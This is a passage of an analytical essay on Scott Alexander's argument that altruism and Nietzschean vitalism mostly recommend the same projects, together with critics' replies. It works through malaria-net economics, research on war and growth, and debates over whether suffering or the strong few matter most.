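# Scott Alexander's "Altruism and Vitalism as Fellow Travelers": the argument and the replies

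## What dispute was the essay written to settle?

Scott Alexander published *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in early August 2024. He argues that people who want to reduce suffering and people who want a strong, heroic civilisation should mostly back the same projects. He thinks the two aims conflict only when someone pushes them to an extreme, where neither makes much sense. He says any remaining disagreement can wait until after the Singularity, the hypothesised point at which AI drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or steer. The exact day of publication is less certain than the week. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* lists the essay just before a digest of readers' comments, which an archive index with an entry on *master morality* dates to 8 August.

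Alexander, a psychiatrist, belonged to one of the two sides in the dispute. He is a long-time member of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. In *My Left Kidney* (2023), he described giving a kidney to a stranger, which he felt able to do largely because he had met so many people in the movement who had already done it. Many members pledge a tenth of their income for life, according to The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, which counts Alexander among the movement's leaders.

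### Masters and slaves

The dispute began over terms from Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, who described two moral codes: master morality, which prizes strength and excellence, and slave morality, which prizes humility and harmlessness. Alexander summarized Nietzsche's account in his 30 July 2024 post, *Matt Yglesias Considered As The Nietzschean Superman*, after warning readers that he had read some of Nietzsche's books and had not understood them.

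As Alexander tells Nietzsche's story, "good" in the Bronze Age meant "noble", and a hero like Achilles was good because he was strong, healthy, rich and skilled at whatever he tried. Commoners had to conclude that they were no good, and people cannot live with that belief for long. So they built a code in which they came out on top. In it, the strong were tyrants, the rich were greedy, and the best thing a man could do was to make less of himself. Nietzsche, on this account, thought the new code arose among the Jews, as a persecuted people, and that Christianity then spread it through Rome and beyond. It ends in the Last Man, who worships mediocrity and attempts nothing. Nietzsche's alternative was the Superman, but Alexander admits to being confused about him, because he sometimes seems to bring back the older master morality, sometimes to combine the two codes, and sometimes to leave both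 behind.

A reader who goes by Hilarius Bookbinder, and who has published an academic book on Nietzsche, wrote that Nietzsche did not want to bring back master morality. Alexander printed the comment in *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche*, the digest of 8 August. Bookbinder said that Nietzsche found the ancient nobles so crude and unreflective that a modern person can barely imagine them, and that nineteen centuries of Christianity have changed human psychology for good. He added that Nietzsche called the guilty conscience an illness only in the sense that pregnancy is one, and wanted something new to come of it.

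Alexander did not find this very helpful. If the Superman is the man who writes new values on new tablets, he asked, what stops anyone from writing "paint everything in the world green" and devoting a life to that? He could not see how a Nietzschean, without some source of value outside the self, could rank conquering Italy above running off with a yoga instructor. He later offered altruism as his own answer to this question.

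His retelling also relies heavily on envy to explain why people at the bottom would want such a code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004) describes a different complaint, that the norms of morality harm the flourishing of the highest human beings. A person could hold that view without caring how the code began.

### "Bad and cruel"

Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, dismissed all of this in *Shut Up About Slave Morality*, which Alexander's July post quotes at length. He wrote that people who attack slave morality "are just objecting to morality", to the idea that one should care about others when there is nothing to gain by it. He thought people follow ordinary morality without being tricked into it, partly from social pressure and partly from a wish to help, which he called a noble impulse.

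Walt Bismarck, a right-wing blogger, took the other side. He compared the destination of altruism to the film *WALL-E*, with its idle humans and their robot servants, and set against it a civilisation of energy and accomplishment. He also attacked the footing of Bulldog's argument. *Some Thoughts on Master Morality*, another reply to Bulldog from the same weeks, reports and endorses Bismarck's rejection of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If no such truths exist, Bulldog cannot simply claim the word "morality" for his own values. He has to argue for them. (That reply ends up somewhere gentler than Bismarck did. Parents tell their children to be nice and then push them towards the best colleges, so most people grow up with both codes, and excellence can live alongside compassion.)

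Alexander opened his July post by siding with Bulldog. He wrote that the right-wing replies mostly amounted to "but I like being bad and cruel", which seemed to prove Bulldog's point. He then set out to make the better case against slave morality that he thought these writers had missed.

Bismarck quickly replied in the comments that he did disagree with Alexander's values and thought them bad, but that Alexander could not just assert that they applied to everybody: "That's not how philosophy works." Several other readers agreed that vitalism deserved a hearing. They described it as a rival moral system that aims at life, glory and strength, whereas altruism aims at happiness. They said its supporters reject altruism because it weakens society by spending resources on the sick.

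As the argument continued in the thread, Alexander wrote that he objected less to the content of Bismarck's values than to their style, which assumed that nastiness builds strength. He said that civilisational strength was part of the good, though not all of it, and that Bismarck might be mistaken about how to get it. This reply already contains most of the August essay's argument. Two people who disagree about what ultimately matters may still be having a factual argument about what works. Bismarck replied that buying malaria nets was a colossal misallocation of resources that ought to go to projects like colonising Mars.

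In the digest of 8 August, Alexander apologized only for his wording. He had meant that Bismarck liked things that Alexander himself judged bad and cruel, but he had made it sound as though Bismarck was confessing. He granted that Bismarck had a complex and consistent moral system and was not violating it, but he kept his own judgment. He argued that if Hitler replied to his critics that he was acting correctly by a code based on the purity of the German race, nobody would stop calling him bad, because when critics call someone bad, they mean bad by their own standards.

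Alexander is right about the word, because people can only judge by standards they hold. But Bismarck had asked why anyone outside Alexander's circle should adopt those standards, and "because they are mine" does not answer that question. In the August essay, Alexander avoids the question by arguing that people almost never have to choose between altruism and vitalism in practice.

### Greatness for the general welfare

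Alexander could write that essay quickly because he had spent most of the July post trying to combine the two codes. His case against slave morality starts from an essay by the blogger Ozy Brennan on the life goals of dead people. Someone overwhelmed by guilt may want never to anger anyone, to need fewer things, or to take up less space. A corpse does all of this better than a living person can. Brennan suggests replacing such goals with ones the living are better at, like writing a great novel or learning linear algebra. Alexander playfully calls this a master morality manifesto. He adds that if good equals benefits minus harms, master moralists give too much weight to the benefits and slave moralists see only the harms.

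He then criticizes master morality. As Alexander describes him, the influencer Andrew Tate met every criticism by pointing to his strength, success and Bugatti. Alexander wants to be able to despise that without denying that strength and success are good. The novelist Ayn Rand tried to recast the master as an honest capitalist who creates jobs and inventions instead of killing people. She wanted to persuade the strongest people to keep the peace without ever appealing to the common good. Alexander likes that ambition, but he does not think she gave them enough reason to prefer trade to conquest.

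Alexander calls the everyday solution the liberal compromise, and takes the journalist Matt Yglesias, whose motto is "good things are good", as its model. Society lets people be rich or brilliant provided they can say that everyone gains by it, and nobody has to believe this excuse very strongly. Alexander suggests that effective altruists do believe it. They may make themselves or their civilisation greater, as long as the greatness serves the general welfare. A billionaire can give up the gold mansion and use the same talent to improve the world, and a scientific genius can work on malaria. Alexander says he has noticed less self-hatred of a particular kind among effective altruists than among people who pursue success while half believing they should not exist. This is an impression from his own circle, and he offers no figures. He also asks the other side what Caesar is supposed to want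 for Gaul once he has conquered it and has to govern it, if all he cares about is winning.

Bulldog read the post and found little to disagree with. In a comment that appears in the August digest, he agreed that "corpse morality" was common and bad, but called it largely a separate matter from the one he had written about, and doubted that many people see buying more malaria nets as a grand display of master morality. Another commenter, Metaphysiocrat, explained why the two bloggers kept talking past each other. "Master morality" combines a love of dominance with a love of excellence, while "slave morality" combines humility, resistance to bullies, and goodwill towards everyone. Excellence is compatible with universal goodwill, and effective altruism has plenty of both, but dominance is not. The blog Thing of Things made a similar point more bluntly, arguing that barbarian warlords destroyed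 far more fine buildings than they put up, so it is odd to name a love of greatness after them. Alexander's merger of altruism and vitalism works for excellence, but whether vitalists would settle for excellence alone was still open.

The July post ends with a question Alexander can't answer: if the point of life is to help others, what are the others for? Helping must eventually serve something besides more helping, or it becomes what he calls a Ponzi scheme, in which people save meaningless lives until the last one is saved. He describes a loop instead. He wants to be happy so that he can be strong, strong so that he can be helpful, and helpful because it makes him happy. Larger loops include art, children and the glory of civilisation. He compares this to the computer game *Civilization IV*, in which the player mines resources to build units to conquer territory to mine more resources,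 and enjoys it. He thinks there may be an exit somewhere marked "TERMINAL VALUE", meaning something wanted for its own sake, but he expects to go round many more times before he finds it.

The August essay uses the same loop to connect two camps. If happiness makes people strong and strength makes them happy, then someone whose only ultimate goal is happiness has reason to build strength, and a vitalist has reason to make people happy. They can cooperate on a lot without agreeing on the ultimate goal. But the loop gives them no way to choose between happiness and strength when they can't have both, so how much their disagreement matters depends on how often that happens.

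### The essay in outline

Alexander begins by defining altruism as the attempt to make a society happier and reduce its suffering, and vitalism as the attempt to make a society stronger and reduce its weakness. By strength he means "ability to achieve goals (and, in a tie-breaker, ability to win wars)". The two definitions have the same form. He leaves out glory, which he had included when he reported what his commenters believed.

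The argument then goes in four steps.

1. In most normal cases altruism and vitalism recommend the same things, such as curing disease and making a society richer.
2. They diverge in "Extremistan", Nassim Taleb's word for domains ruled by extremes, but there each value also falls apart into outcomes that its own supporters would find horrible.
3. Many of the people who dwell on the divergence are looking for trouble, for instance for an excuse to be cruel.
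4. They should stop, and try in earnest to make society stronger, at which point most of the practical difference would disappear.

Alexander says in a note at the end that, halfway through writing the essay, he found that Richard Chappell had already made some similar points in *The Nietzschean Challenge To Effective Altruism*.

The vitalists Alexander is answering are Nietzsche's admirers on the online right. He does not discuss effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible growth of technology, including AI. Apart from the closing line, which puts off the deepest disagreements until after the Singularity, he mentions AI only in passing, once in a list of things America has produced since the Second World War and once among the discoveries future scientists might make.

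## Do altruism and vitalism recommend the same things in ordinary cases?

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay names five causes that he thinks altruists and vitalists share, and gives each only a sentence or two. He says that healthy societies are happier and stronger than sick ones, and that rich societies are happier and stronger than poor ones. He adds that better technology gives a society more ways to please its people and win its conflicts. He states no exceptions to these claims.

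Alexander says that saving lives is altruistic by definition and also serves the vitalist, because living people are better at achieving their goals than dead ones and a country with more of them can field a bigger army. He makes exceptions for saving someone who wants to die, which isn't altruistic, and saving "useless parasites", which isn't vitalist. Winning wars, he says, is vitalist by definition and altruistic if the winning country was in the right. He also expects altruism and vitalism to overlap more generally, because people like being powerful, so making them stronger usually makes them happier, and giving them what they want makes them more powerful.

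Most of this is hard to dispute for whole societies, but the exceptions may apply to more cases than Alexander suggests. For example, an altruist values a drug that eases arthritis in ninety-year-olds for every hour of pain it relieves. A vitalist can value it too under Alexander's definition of strength as the ability to achieve goals, since buttoning a shirt is a goal. But a vitalist who wants Mars colonies will think the drug adds very little strength. That vitalist would also extend the "parasite" exception to curing disease, and would apply it to much of medicine.

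In a war, what vitalists want depends on whose strength they care about. Vitalists in each country can hope their own side wins, while an altruist can think at most one side is in the right. Alexander's definition refers to "a society", but later in the essay he talks about strengthening humanity, which is a different goal. Someone who wants to strengthen humanity has a reason to care how productive Kenyans are, but someone who wants a strong America has much less reason to care.

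### A good project and the best project

Even if altruists and vitalists agree that a project is good, they may disagree about whether to fund it next. The fictional scores below show what a million dollars would buy on each scale.

| Project (invented scores) | Welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets against malaria | 9 | 3 |
| A power grid for a poor region | 7 | 7 |
| Rocket research | 2 | 9 |

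Every score is positive, so both camps should welcome any of these projects. But with a million dollars to spend, the altruist buys malaria nets and the vitalist buys rockets. When Bismarck called the nets a colossal misallocation of resources, he was objecting to ranking them above other projects, and he could do that while accepting everything Alexander says about healthy societies.

The two can still gain by cooperating. If each spends a million on their own favourite project, they get 11 points of welfare and 12 of strength between them. If they both pay for power grids, they get 14 of each. This depends on the grid being nearly as good as the favourites. If it scored only 5 on each scale, they would get 10 of each and would do better to fund their favourites. So the case for an alliance depends partly on how many projects do well on both scales, and Alexander doesn't try to count them.

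Alexander answers the ranking complaint by saying that malaria work probably isn't the fastest way to speed up economic growth, but it isn't the most effective way to reduce suffering either. Effective altruists talk about it because researchers have studied it well and it can absorb almost limitless money. He says he doesn't know whether vitalists have a proven project that could work at a similar scale, because they haven't worked out their philosophy in enough practical detail.

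He adds that if such projects existed, vitalists would probably find they couldn't bring themselves to give more than about a tenth of their time or money, and most effective altruists don't give more than that either. He thinks this would humble them, and that somebody curing diseases is a decent ally compared with the vast majority of people, who do nothing to strengthen the world. He expects the two camps to end up like effective altruism and progress studies, a movement that studies how scientific and economic progress happens and how to get more of it. Those groups work on similar projects with different emphases, and he calls them natural coalition partners on most topics.

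This is a good answer to a vitalist who complains about nets while doing nothing else. It is weaker against Bismarck, because he and Alexander have different alternative uses of the money in mind. Buying nets is a gain for both camps if the donor would otherwise have bought a yacht, but a loss for the vitalist if the donor would otherwise have paid for rockets. Alexander can fairly reply that few donors to malaria charities would otherwise have funded a Mars colony.

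### The malaria sum

Alexander uses malaria to try to show the overlap in dollars. He first answers the charge that saving people from malaria is "dysgenic", meaning that it preserves the weak. He says the average person who dies of it is three or four years old, and that such children die because their immune systems haven't developed yet. The age pattern supports him. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the charity evaluator GiveWell attributes about 70% of the world's malaria deaths to African children under five.

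Alexander then calculates the economic effect of saving a life in Kenya, where the average person makes $2,000 a year. If a donor spends $4,000 to save someone who goes on to work for thirty years, the donor has added $60,000 minus $4,000, or $56,000, to world GDP. He thinks this probably beats saving people in rich countries, who earn more but cost far more to save.

A child of three won't start work for about fifteen years, though, and money that arrives later is worth less, because money in hand today can earn a return in the meantime. Economists allow for this by discounting. If Y is yearly output, C is the cost of saving the life and r is the discount rate, the net gain in today's money is

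Y × [1 − (1 + r)^−30] / r × (1 + r)^−15 − C.

The bracketed term, divided by r, converts thirty years of output into a single sum, and the next term discounts that sum back fifteen years. With Alexander's inputs, the gain falls from $56,000 to about $15,200 at a discount rate of 4%, and to about $500 at 10%.

His inputs are still fairly accurate. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Kenya* gives $2,132 for 2024. GiveWell expects its 2026 grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) to avert about 67,000 deaths for $276 million, or roughly $4,120 each, although the grant covers only part of the cost of distributing the nets. But those nets are going to a much poorer country than Kenya. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for the Democratic Republic of the Congo* gives $649 for 2024.

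| Inputs | No discounting | 4% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: $2,000 a year, $4,000 a life | $56,000 | $15,200 | $500 |
| Kenya: $2,132 a year, $4,120 a life | $59,900 | $16,400 | $700 |
| DRC: $649 a year, $4,120 a life | $15,400 | $2,100 | −$2,700 |

The Kenyan row uses the cost figure for the DRC, where nets are unusually good value because, by GiveWell's estimate, the death rate from malaria among young children without nets is among the highest of any place where it has recently funded them. In the DRC row, the gain disappears at a discount rate of about 5.6%. The discount rate stands for what the money could earn elsewhere, so a vitalist who knows of a project that returns 10% a year has no reason, on this calculation alone, to buy nets for the DRC. An altruist has a reason to buy them whatever the discount rate, because they save a child's life.

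Alexander's estimate leaves out several things, some of which would raise it and others lower it. He assumes that incomes stay constant, but Kenya's GDP per head, unadjusted for inflation, has grown roughly fivefold from about $415 in 2000, so a child saved today will probably earn more than today's average. GDP per head is also a rough measure of what one more worker adds. It understates the amount by counting children, who produce little, and overstates it by including returns on land and machinery, which an extra worker doesn't bring.

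People also consume most of what they produce. For an altruist, that consumption is the goal. A vitalist who wants a surplus for great projects would have to subtract the cost of the worker's food, clothes and housing, and perhaps of fifteen years of childhood as well, which leaves much less than $2,000 a year. Alexander also compares the nets only with other ways of saving lives, while a vitalist would want to see them compared with rockets, laboratories or roads.

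Alexander answers some vitalists' claim that Kenya produces nothing useful by saying that its economy is worth $100 billion and exports $7 billion of goods. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Kenya* puts the economy at about $136 billion for 2025. Alexander also argues that even people who wish Africa's population would go away should want Africa to be able to look after itself, since the population won't go away, and that curing malaria would help.

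His better economic argument concerns the people who catch malaria and survive. GiveWell expects the DRC grant to pay for 46 million nets that nobody would otherwise have handed out. That is nearly 700 nets for each death averted, so most of the children sleeping under them would have lived anyway. Alexander says malaria probably costs people a couple of IQ points, weakens their impulse control and holds back economic growth. If so, the largest gain in strength could come from children his calculation leaves out.

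In *Malaria Eradication in the Americas* (2008), Bleakley tested whether childhood malaria lowers adult income, using the campaigns against the disease in the southern United States around 1920 and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in the 1950s. In each country, some regions had a lot of malaria and others had almost none. People born after the campaigns began got the full benefit in childhood, while people who were already adults got none. If childhood malaria lowers adult income, people from malarial regions should start to catch up with everyone else among those born late enough to benefit as children, and Bleakley found that they did. Comparing the most malarial areas with the least, he put the effect on income at about 12% in the United States and up to 40% in Latin America. He estimated that persistent childhood infection cuts adult income by about half.

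GiveWell relies partly on this work when it values malaria charities, so one of its researchers reanalysed it with newer census data in *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas*. The income result mostly held for Latin America. The evidence was weaker for the United States, where the South had been catching up for decades and the timing of the gains didn't clearly match the campaign. The evidence that eradication improved literacy was weaker still.

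*Malaria Eradication and Economic Outcomes in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a study of a campaign in Uganda in 1959 and 1960, warns that results from elsewhere may not apply in Africa, because the main malaria parasite there often kills, while those common in the Americas rarely do. Still, Bleakley's evidence supports Alexander better than Alexander's own calculation does. It gives a vitalist who doubts that saving a poor child adds much strength a separate reason to want the surviving children healthy.

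### War and the cuckoo clock

Some vitalists reply that Alexander has left out conflict, which they consider the best source of strength. Orson Welles's character makes the famous version of this argument in the film *The Third Man*, saying that Italy under the Borgias had thirty years of murder and bloodshed and produced Michelangelo and Leonardo, while Switzerland had five hundred years of peace and produced the cuckoo clock. If progress happens this way, a vitalist should promote war and an altruist should oppose it.

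Alexander answers with his own comparison, between America and Iraq. America, he says, has been at peace since the Second World War, apart from foreign wars like Vietnam that didn't much change life at home. In that time it produced the computing revolution, the internet, the moon landing, the laser and the smartphone, among other things. Iraq has had about eight major wars and "didn't even get a cuckoo clock out of it". He concedes that America has eight times Iraq's population, but says that Italy has the same advantage over Switzerland. He wants readers to think concretely about what war does to a country, and he expects Russia and Ukraine to keep falling behind until their war ends.

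Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether the inventions on Alexander's list were products of peace. One commenter who took Alexander's side conceded the moon landing and GPS, and called the microwave oven a draw because its magnetron was largely a wartime device. He didn't concede the smartphone. He argued that its descent from soldiers' radios no more makes it a product of war than does its copper, which the phalanxes of Alexander the Great used in their armour. He thought the war had harmed computing, because Britain put its best people to work on codebreaking and then classified the results, which others had to rediscover over the following decades. More generally, he said, a country at war badly wants inventions but has sent many of its young scientists to the front.

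Tracing the origins of inventions this way can't settle much, since almost every invention draws on both military and academic work. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what happened to 60 economies after wars began, using data from 1870 to 2023. They separated countries with fighting on their own soil from countries that fought only abroad.

Federle and colleagues found that in a country that hosts a war of average intensity, output falls nearly 10% below its earlier trend after about four years. It takes about twelve years to recover fully, although the average war in the data lasts only three. Total factor productivity, a measure of how much a country gets out of its workers and machines, also drops sharply. Courts become less independent and elections less fair. Winning helps, but countries that win a war on their own soil still lose output. To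 check that bad economies weren't causing the wars, Federle and colleagues looked only at interstate wars without a short-term economic motive, and the results barely changed.

Countries that fought only on other people's soil did much better. On average, their output stayed on trend, and their productivity may have risen slightly, though not by enough to distinguish from chance. America is one of the few countries in the data that never counts as a war site, because Federle and colleagues exclude remote islands such as Hawaii. In the Gulf War, Iraq was a war site and America was a belligerent fighting abroad. Alexander's comparison therefore supports the claim that having a war at home is ruinous, but it doesn't show whether a country gains from fighting abroad or from preparing to fight.

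The vitalist has some good evidence on preparation, because some of America's peacetime inventiveness grew out of a war. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that paid for much of the US government's wartime research. They found that the money helped create clusters of technology firms across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

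However, Gross and Sampat measured the effect of research money, which a government can spend without going to war. The vitalist's best reply is that governments don't spend it, or don't spend as much, until they are frightened. Alexander partly accepts this. He grants that the Cold War inspired good work on both sides, along with trillions of dollars of waste. He also counts capitalism as a kind of conflict, but points out that Bell Labs was famously productive because it belonged to a monopoly. He would like both camps to work out which kinds of rivalry produce progress without nuclear war. Vitalists who want rivalry and research budgets can agree to that, but those who want actual war have to account for the decade of output lost wherever the fighting takes place.

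### Suffering and greatness

The other argument that altruism and vitalism diverge in ordinary life is that suffering builds character or produces greatness, so altruists who remove it will leave the world comfortable and mediocre. Alexander replies with a list of great achievers who, he says, had great childhoods: Bill Gates, Steve Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg, Caesar, Napoleon, Einstein and von Neumann. If success were proportional to suffering, he argues, refugees from Gaza would take all the places at the best colleges in the West. He points out that millions of poor people and war victims have instead gone through constant horrible trauma without much benefit.

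Alexander's list of seven famous people refutes the claim that nobody achieves greatness without a miserable childhood, since a single counterexample, such as Einstein, is enough. But a vitalist rarely needs to claim that much, and can say instead that hardship improves the odds. The list can't test that, because Alexander picked the names and an opponent could pick seven others. A test would have to compare how often comfortable children and unlucky ones go on to do great things.

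The joke about refugees is closer to such a comparison, but it mixes up suffering with lack of opportunity. A child in a war zone suffers and also lacks good schools, money and useful connections. When few such children become billionaires, it may be because suffering is useless, or because they never got the chance to use what it taught them.

Alexander's most striking case is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation. He describes her as unable to feel pain, anxiety, fear or any other negative emotion. She has been a successful wife, mother and teacher, and is generally liked and considered excellent at her job. He admits that she may not have achieved greatness, but says he once talked to an impressive, well-known person he can't name who seems to have a milder version of the condition. Cameron is good evidence that a person can be competent and kind without suffering.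 But one case can't show that a whole society would turn out that way, and readers can't check his account of the unnamed person.

Bleakley's malaria research tests the effects of one kind of suffering more systematically. Children born after the anti-malaria campaigns had fewer fevers and less anaemia than those born before, and the ones from malarial regions grew up to earn more. If childhood illness taught the earlier children grit, it wasn't enough to make up for the damage. This counts against the view that misery in general makes people stronger. Alexander similarly doubts that the answer is to "dial up the pain and suffering in some scattershot global sense".

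Alexander allows that a child can be spoiled, but he thinks it takes more than Zuckerberg's two loving parents, upper-class suburb and prep school. He can't see why a vitalist would object to giving every child a similar upbringing, and many vitalists wouldn't. Altruists want to abolish malaria, but they have no reason to abolish difficulties that people choose, such as hard training or a risky expedition. However, Bleakley measured average incomes, so a vitalist who cares mainly about producing a few Napoleons can accept all of his results and still think that some kind of hardship helps to produce such people.

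## Does Alexander describe vitalism and its defenders fairly?

Some of the agreement between altruists and vitalists comes from the way Alexander defines strength. If strength is the ability to achieve goals, almost anything an altruist does for people also strengthens them. If a man wants to spend his evenings watching television, a bigger television makes him stronger. The passengers in *WALL-E*, Bismarck's example, want drinks and have robots to fetch them, so they count as strong too. Their society would rank highly under Alexander's definition on everything but war, which he uses only to break ties.

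A vitalist could tighten the definition by asking who has the ability. The robots can fetch drinks, but the passengers still can't do much. The vitalist could also ask how hard the goals are, because anyone can achieve more of their goals by wanting less. Altruism and vitalism would still overlap a lot, since a child who doesn't catch malaria grows up able to do more by any measure. But comfort, which altruists care about, would no longer count as strength.

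Around the time of the essay, Alexander described actual vitalists quite differently. When a reader called master morality "pro life", he objected in the Astral Codex Ten digest that vitalism doesn't require people to keep themselves safe or save anyone else, and that people more often use it to recommend the opposite. Yet his essay lists saving lives among the causes that altruists and vitalists share. The two claims are consistent if the essay is about what vitalists ought to conclude and the digest is about what they say. But then he has shown that altruists agree with conclusions he drew for the vitalists. One critic complained that he had merely redefined vitalism as a different form of altruism.

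### The highest type

The fullest reply of this kind is Arjun Panickssery's *Altruism and Nietzscheanism Aren't Fellow Travelers*, which he also posted on a forum for effective altruists on 9 August 2024 under the title *Altruism and Vitalism Aren't Fellow Travelers*. He thinks Alexander gets the vitalist's goal wrong. As Panickssery reads him, Nietzsche believed that everyone belongs to a type that limits the kind of life they can lead, and that only a few people are capable of great things. Panickssery concludes that a vitalist tries to uplift the highest type of person, or at least not to impede them, rather than to raise the average strength of the population.

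Alexander's vitalist wants to increase the total strength of everyone in a society. Panickssery's vitalist cares about the strength of the few strongest people and hardly at all about everyone else's. A bed net that protects one child from malaria almost certainly increases the total, but it increases the strength of the strongest few only if that child grows up to be one of them.

Panickssery says this leads to disagreements over ordinary policy. Vitalists might give more educational resources to the most gifted children and tax breaks to adult geniuses. They would object to taxes and customs that push such people towards altruism and away from their obsessions, and they wouldn't try to relieve a genius's suffering if that could interrupt the work. They might also give lower priority to the poorest and least healthy. Panickssery points out that most US federal spending goes on social services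 and insurance for the sick, the poor and the old. In his extreme case, a society like Sparta uses a test to select the top tenth as citizens, who are free to write poetry, while the other nine-tenths are slaves and can't get in their way.

How far vitalism conflicts with altruism depends on which half of Panickssery's definition a vitalist emphasizes. Someone who only wants society not to impede the highest type has no reason to object when a dentist gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets. That vitalist objects to compulsory taxes and to a culture that makes a composer feel guilty for composing. But someone who wants to uplift the highest type needs money to do it, so music schools and malaria nets compete for the same funds.

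Some of the policies also seem poorly targeted. One reader asked why paying taxes like an ordinary person would hurt people who are so great. A poet who earns very little pays very little income tax, so most of the benefit of a tax break would go to people who are already rich, whether or not they are geniuses. Panickssery also suggests that society might do the reverse and keep geniuses poor and isolated, so that they don't become decadent and stop creating. He doesn't say which policy would produce more art, so his vitalist can't yet choose between them. Nietzsche was himself one of the sick. The writer Sam Kriss, whom Alexander quotes in the Astral Codex Ten digest, says that Nietzsche caught dysentery and diphtheria and then had headaches and nausea for the rest of his life.

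Panickssery thinks vitalism and altruism can be reconciled only if the vitalist assumption that some people produce nothing of value coincides with a factual claim an altruist could defend. One such claim would be that some people are suited to advancing humanity while everyone else can only get in the way. Otherwise, he says, utilitarians will always find ridiculous the vitalist fear of a meaningless existence that only a few creative geniuses can redeem.

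An altruist can accept half of the factual claim. A small number of people may well make most of the great discoveries, and if so, an altruist should want to find and fund them. The other half, that everyone else can only get in the way, is much harder to believe, because geniuses need other people to grow their food and teach them to read.

A reader of Panickssery's post made a similar point about whole countries. The reader, whose middle-income country was poor a generation ago, thinks development raises the share of people who reach the top, perhaps from one in a million to between ten and a hundred in a million. In a country of 50 million, that would be an increase from 50 people to between 500 and 5,000. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning holds even if people's types are fixed at birth, since a potential genius who dies at three or never goes to school won't produce anything.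 The reader went abroad on a government scholarship, has relatives who attended programmes for gifted children, and thinks richer countries can afford more of both.

The reader also claims that there is no trade-off over a long enough time, which goes too far. A government with a fixed budget this year must choose between a clinic and a scholarship, and the vitalist will choose the scholarship more often. But the argument does support counting many of Alexander's causes as shared, since a vitalist who wants more geniuses has good reason to want healthier and richer countries.

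Panickssery's correction also fits Nietzsche, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes him, better than it fits the people Alexander was arguing with. Bismarck and the readers who defended vitalism wanted stronger societies, so Alexander's definition is a reasonable summary of their goals, though it leaves out glory. But he was wrong to present it as an answer to people who had accused him of misunderstanding Nietzsche.

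Other readers doubted that greatness and kindness conflict. One wrote that truly excellent people could easily be both creative and helpful, and that it would be rather pathetic if someone could express vitality only by keeping others in poverty. Another replied that the drive to become stronger matters more than strength itself, and that people who receive help may come to depend on it or lose the need to grow. This factual claim about the effects of help is plausible for some kinds of help, such as doing a teenager's homework, but very implausible for preventing malaria in a toddler.

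### Sweeping Beethoven's floor

Richard Chappell, whom Alexander credits with making some similar points first, gives ordinary people a much larger role. Chappell is sympathetic to utilitarianism and wrote *The Nietzschean Challenge To Effective Altruism* as a devil's advocate. He had noticed that most critics of effective altruism say only that it falls short of its own values, and he wanted to find the best objection to those values. He settled on perfectionism, the view that excellence or achievement, not happiness, makes a life or a civilisation good.

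He takes his version of Nietzsche from the philosopher Andrew Huddleston. On Huddleston's reading, people can be wrong about what is good for them, just as they can be wrong about which nutrients they need. They aren't born with worth and have to earn it through great accomplishments, which matter more than pleasure or comfort. Huddleston's Nietzsche also gives credit for helping others accomplish great things. Someone who can't compose can sweep Beethoven's floor, and will have a better life than a comfortable, free person in a decadent modern country. So will a serf who works on Chartres cathedral, or even a slave who builds the pyramids. The idle rich fare worst on this view. Chappell compares the credit for helpers to the way effective altruists give credit to donors as well as to the charity workers they pay for.

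Panickssery's Spartan slaves matter only because they might get in the way, whereas Huddleston's labourers share in the achievement. Altruists will still find Huddleston's view hard to accept, because the slave at the pyramids didn't choose the work, and Nietzsche, as Huddleston reads him, says the work was good for the slave whether or not he wanted it.

Chappell expects perfectionists and effective altruists to agree that humanity should avoid extinction and that fewer children should die in infancy, but he thinks their other priorities would differ. Perfectionists would fund a worldwide search for missing Einsteins and Beethovens, and would see little value in health programmes that make people comfortable without developing their talents. They would consider animal welfare a distraction, which Chappell calls an appalling implication of the view. They would be much keener than effective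 altruists to fund opera houses and museums, at least enough to keep the best ones going. They would also worry more about the shape of the long-term future, because technology might make people more and more comfortable without making them excellent at anything.

The two values also differ in where extra money does the most good. A hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person's welfare than for a rich person's, so an altruist has a reason to direct money towards the poor. Chappell suggests that excellence might work the other way, with each further improvement worth more than the last. If so, a perfectionist should concentrate resources on a few very talented people, because two decent symphonies don't add up to one great one. An altruist and a perfectionist could then agree about every fact and still spend money quite differently.

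Chappell thinks Nietzschean perfectionism is mistaken, mainly because it dismisses suffering. But he finds its attack on hedonism compelling, and would like people to aim for futures in which they are both happy and excellent. He claims only "some (limited) overlap" between the practical advice of the two views. Alexander claims much more overlap, saying if he wanted to strengthen humanity as much as possible, he would consider effective altruists "99%-allies".

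A commenter on Chappell's essay argued that altruism and vitalism overlap more than Chappell had allowed. The commenter wrote that ending extreme suffering would itself be a huge cultural achievement, and that most people already count the eradication of smallpox among the greatest human feats of the twentieth century. Chappell called this an excellent point. The argument works best for projects that can be finished. Handing out nets in the same district for the fifth time doesn't feel like a great cultural achievement, although Nietzsche, who on Huddleston's reading gives credit to floor-sweepers, might count it as part of one.

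Another commenter gave a gloomier reason for the two camps to cooperate. This reader claimed that nobody today writes symphonies as good as those of the eighteenth century or novels as good as those of the nineteenth, so an ambitious young person might as well reduce suffering, where progress is still possible. Someone else disagreed about the novels and recommended the Booker Prize shortlists.

### Dominance and excellence

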